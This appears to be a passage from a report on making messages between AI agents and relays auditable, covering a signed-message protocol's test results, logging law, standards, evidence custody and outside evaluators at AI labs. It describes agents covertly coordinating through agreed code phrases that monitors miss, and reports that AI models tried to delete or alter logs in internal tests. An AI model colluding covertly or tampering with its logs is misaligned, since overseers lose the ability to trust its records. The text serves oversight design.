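*PCM* reports a test with 926 messages based on real tool calls, of which 712 were false. The receiver rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, or 1.4%. Models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of the false messages, mostly because they verify who sent a message rather than whether it is true.

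All ten accepted messages used stale evidence. In five, a software test had passed and then failed after someone changed the code, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice, and the sender cited the first version. These claims assert only that the cited events happened, which is true.

A sender could cite an event in the log but leave out a later record, such as a failed test. Receivers can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence. They can also check a file's content if they have a copy. A proposed later version would make the sender include every log record between the cited event and the message. The signer would state which record is the latest, and hashes would link the records, so the sender could not leave out the failed test. Each later record would add about 1 kilobyte.

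The protocol also rejected 2 of 83 honest messages. In both cases the agent had reached a website that returned a "page not found" error, but the log recorded only that the request had failed. The protocol marked another 12 honest messages as unproven because they omitted a required detail about an approval.

The 1.4% figure doesn't estimate how often the protocol would fail in use, because the researcher chose the kinds of false messages and how many of each to include. In an earlier round, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 false messages, and 13 of those exposed faults in the rules. The final result came after those faults were fixed, on a set that contained most of the same messages. False messages from someone else might expose more faults.

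### The trusted signer and free text

The current version uses one key for everything, so anyone who obtains the signer's key can write messages as any of its agents, invent approvals and fabricate log records. Fabricated log records are harder to pass off if receivers require witnesses to sign the checkpoints, but witnesses do not sign the messages or permissions. An executor could also record a successful web request under the name of a command-line tool, creating false evidence that a test had passed. The signer should therefore run outside the agent's control and, for an audit of R, outside R's control too.

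A message can also contain free text. The signature covers this text, so R can't change it unnoticed, but the checker doesn't read it. If A writes "our payment cleared this morning", B has only A's word for it, because none of the four claim types covers payments.

The limit is deliberate, because every receiver has to reach the same result from the same message. Two separately written checkers agreed on all 926. A new type of claim needs an exact rule for when it is proven, unproven or failed. Such a rule may be possible for "the bank recorded a payment of $5,000", but not for every sentence that two agents might exchange. The protocol also doesn't help a relay that has to reword messages, because any change to the text breaks the signature. R would have to forward the signed original along with its reworded version.

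### Exact copies with hidden meanings

Even when R forwards a message byte for byte, an auditor can confirm only that the words arrived unchanged, not what A and B use them to mean. Suppose A and B have agreed that "by Friday" means "raise your prices next week" and "before the weekend" means "keep them as they are". If R forwards an order containing "by Friday", all the hashes match, but the auditor reads the phrase as an ordinary delivery date and misses the instruction to raise prices.

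Rewording might disrupt this code, since R could happen to replace one phrase with the other. It would not disrupt a code based on the quantity, such as ordering 401 units instead of 400, because R has to preserve the quantity.

Agents can also exchange data that isn't meant for people to read. Some systems pass on part of a model's internal state, a large set of numbers, instead of text. A draft extension described in *PCM* would record the size and hash of such a transfer, so the receiver could check that it got the data the sender declared. The paper notes that the record would not prove what the data means.

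An exact log is still useful if someone uncovers the code later. An investigator could then look for each use of "by Friday" and check whether B's prices rose the following week. If the log contained only R's summaries, the phrase might be missing.

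## What do law, standards and audit practice require?

From December 2027, EU law will require some companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. It does not expressly require those logs to be tamper-evident, and it will not cover most orders between companies' agents. Older rules for US securities firms and for registered electronic delivery in the EU are stricter. For most relays, any duty to keep good records and open them to an auditor will have to come from a contract.

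### Logging under the EU AI Act

The Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it has one of the uses, or belongs to one of the kinds of product, that the Act lists. Three provisions deal with the logs of these systems:

- Article 12 is about design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
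- Article 19 applies to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for logs under its control.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Zhao objects that, for other systems, the article requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

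None of the three provisions mentions hashes, signatures or any other protection against later edits. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might argue that an unprotected log fails this requirement, but the article is aimed at outsiders, not at an operator that edits its own records.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as lifts.

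Buying 400 units of stock is not an Annex III use, so the Act would not normally require anyone to log A's order. If A ranked job applicants, its provider and deployer would have to keep its logs. That duty covers only logs they control, though, and R might be neither the provider nor the deployer. If a dispute arose in the eighth month, they might already have lawfully deleted the logs. Article 21 gives public authorities access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request, but gives no such right to an auditor hired by A or B.

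### Records of US broker-dealers

Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they must keep the business communications they send and receive for at least three years, and keep them easily accessible for the first two. A firm that stores them electronically has two options:

- It can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase during the retention period.
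- It can keep a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where that applies, from which the firm can re-create the original record.

The SEC added the second option in 2022. Under either option, someone who changed A's price from $12.50 to $13.50 a month later should not be able to destroy the original. But the rule does not require a hash chain or a checkpoint outside the firm, so an auditor still has to trust whoever administers the storage. The system must also check automatically that it stores records completely and accurately, but this check cannot detect a message that never reached the system.

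The rule's access requirement is a useful model for relays. Either a senior executive or an outside party must have independent access to the records and must promise to give them to regulators if the firm does not. For a relay, an outside party would be the better choice, because the operator's executive has the same interests as the operator.

### Registered delivery under eIDAS

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 covers a service closer to a relay: electronic registered delivery, the electronic counterpart of registered post. It defines this as a service that transmits data between other parties, provides evidence of sending and receipt, and protects the data against loss, theft, damage and unauthorised changes.

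A court may not reject evidence from such a service merely because it is electronic. If the service is "qualified", the court must also presume that the data are intact, that the identified sender sent them, that the identified addressee received them and that the recorded times are accurate. To qualify, a service must meet conditions that include these:

1. A provider that a public authority has approved and supervises must run it.
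2. It must identify the sender with a high level of confidence, and identify the addressee before delivery.
3. The provider's signature or seal must make any change to the data detectable.
4. The service must clearly indicate to both sides any change it needed to make in order to deliver the data.
5. A qualified timestamp must record the time of sending, receipt and any change.

If R were a qualified service, this would largely settle the dispute in which R claims delivery and B denies it, because B would have to produce evidence that the order did not arrive. The parties would still depend on a trusted third party, the relay itself, which outside auditors would check at least every two years. If a qualified provider breaches its duties and someone suffers a loss, the law also presumes that the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

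The presumption covers the identified company or person, so it does not settle whether agent A had authority to order. The fourth condition would suit a relay that changes a file format for delivery, but it fits poorly with a gateway that summarises messages, because delivery rarely requires a summary.

A 2024 amendment created another status, the qualified electronic ledger. The law presumes that the ledger's records are intact and in the right order, and it requires the provider to make any later change immediately detectable. This requirement for a tamper-evident log applies only to providers that choose to seek the status.

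| Law | Who has to follow it | Minimum retention | Protection against changes | Proof of receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Usually six months | None specified | None |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Three years for communications | Storage that nobody can erase, or a full trail of changes | None |
| eIDAS, qualified delivery | Providers that seek qualified status | An appropriate period | A signature or seal that reveals changes | Yes, presumed valid |

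### Finished standards and drafts

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Of the four documents below, only RFC 9943 is finished. It is the standard by Birkholz and colleagues described earlier, also known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The status of the other three comes from Zhao's September 2026 survey.

| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
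| RFC 9943 (SCITT) | Published | Issuers sign statements; a service checks them against its policy, adds them to an append-only log and returns a receipt |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, at the voting stage since 28 August 2026 | Requirements and a common information model for logging events in AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | European draft, under approval | Logging, as part of a framework for trustworthy AI |
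| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Draft by an IETF working group | Identity and permissions for agents, with tamper-evident audit records |

The European draft could have the greatest legal effect. If the European Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it can be presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act it covers. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 24970 does not have that effect by itself.

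Of the three drafts, only AIMS is known to require tamper evidence explicitly. That requirement applies to software that implements the draft and creates no legal duty. Zhao also found that the seven minimum audit fields in AIMS include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A tamper-evident log could therefore record that A placed an order but omit the $12.50. OWASP, a software security organisation, advises operators to log such details. Zhao proposes adding them to the AIMS fields and tying each person's approval to the exact details approved.

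Broader guidance is less specific. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. NIST's draft AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves complete systems to future work.

A and B can specify the exact fields, canonical form, checkpoint schedule and witnesses in their contract with R without waiting for the drafts. They can also name a finished standard where one fits.

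### Fixing the decision rule first

Before accepting an engagement, an auditor working under the international standard ISAE 3000 checks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao applies the same test to claims about agents and advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records.

For R, the claim might be that every order it accepted from A in March reached B with the same price, quantity and payment condition. The parties would name the policy and the records, and would also agree on which changes are permitted, how many orders the auditor will check, and whether a missing record counts as a failure, an open question or a permitted deletion.

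If R and the auditor waited until after the comparison to set the rule for which changes are harmless, R could excuse a mismatch by declaring that kind of change harmless. The auditor could also broaden the rule to find fault.

A precise claim can be much narrower than the public statement it came from. In Zhao's email example, described earlier, the checkable version covers only March emails with attachments and accepts a single approval for a batch. An audit report should therefore print both versions, so readers don't take a result about March attachments as proof of the broader promise.

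Zhao suggests that before signing a contract, buyers ask a vendor that advertises "tamper-proof logs" which record the agent does not write, and whether the buyer's own auditor can get it.

### Custody and access

If R keeps its log and its signing key on one server, an intruder can rewrite the order and sign the new version. Moving the key to another company helps only if that company checks each checkpoint before signing, as a witness does.

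Splitting custody of the logs within one firm gives weaker protection. In Zhao's email example, separate teams export the permissions log and the mail gateway's log, while the operator supplies the agent's own log. One team would struggle to hide a mistake from the others, but all of them work for the same firm, and nobody outside it holds a checkpoint.

The auditor also needs access that R cannot cancel when a problem comes to light. R could send each new entry immediately to an outside storage company, encrypted if necessary. A and B would be parties to the storage contract, so R could not end it alone. Someone other than R would hold the decryption keys in reserve. R could still stop sending new entries, but the earlier ones would survive, and the date of the last delivery would show when R stopped.

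### Handling, keeping and losing evidence

Once the auditor has a copy of the log, R may claim that the auditor altered it. A chain of custody guards against this. It is a continuous record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. For a log file, the procedure could be:

1. R exports the file, and R and the auditor each compute its hash.
2. Both sign a note with the hash, the time, the software used and the checkpoint the file should match.
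3. The auditor stores the original file untouched and works on a copy.
4. Anyone who receives the file later recomputes the hash and adds a signed entry to the note.

The note protects the file only from the moment of export. For earlier changes, the auditor depends on the checkpoint.

The retention period should cover the time in which A or B could bring a claim, and deletion should stop as soon as either reports a dispute, as far as privacy law allows. The parties should keep the key records, the witnessed checkpoints and the definition of the canonical form for as long as they keep the messages.

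Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log separately from the verdict on the claim, but doesn't say who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle it. If R faced no consequences for losing records, it would have an incentive to lose the damaging ones. A contract can counter that incentive by making R pay for any record it fails to produce, whatever the record would have shown. R then pays even if the auditor leaves open whether messages were altered.

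### What the AI companies' evaluators can see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators study AI models and safety practices, not relays, but their agreements are instructive for relay auditors, who must also judge a company from evidence it controls.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ considerably. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports METR's terms at Anthropic, Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the commentator thezvi quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI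 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts, for six weeks | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, over four months |
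| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

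Limits on access affect what an evaluator can discover. None of the evaluators at OpenAI can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

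OpenAI decides whether to grant each of Transluce's requests for more access. As a partial remedy for refusals, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A relay's auditor should insist on the same right to publish, since a refusal to open certain log entries is informative.

Redaction can leave a conclusion public while hiding the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a project separate from the embedded arrangement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted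 that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. An auditor could publish a salted hash of each redacted item, so that anyone allowed to see the evidence later could confirm it was the same evidence.

A right to approve the whole report threatens independence more. Anthropic's newest evaluators need its approval to publish, although the company plans to let more established evaluators publish without approval. If R had this right, it could release clean audits and block damaging ones, and readers would learn little from the published reports about how often R altered messages. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October.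 Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The companies also choose their evaluators, and OpenAI can vet individual members of Transluce's team. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that a voluntary EU code for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

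Even evaluators with good access can do weaker work if they have too little time. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them said the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

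Neither company's reported terms cover log integrity. Evaluators get transcripts and monitoring records, but no promise that those records are complete, no checkpoints held outside the company and no independent list to compare them with. An evaluator could read every transcript it received without learning that one was missing. This gap matters even if the company is honest, because OpenAI's models have tried to delete or change logs in internal tests. A company could close the gap by starting to give its evaluators signed checkpoints when a training run begins, and by letting them compare the transcripts with a log written by a separate system.
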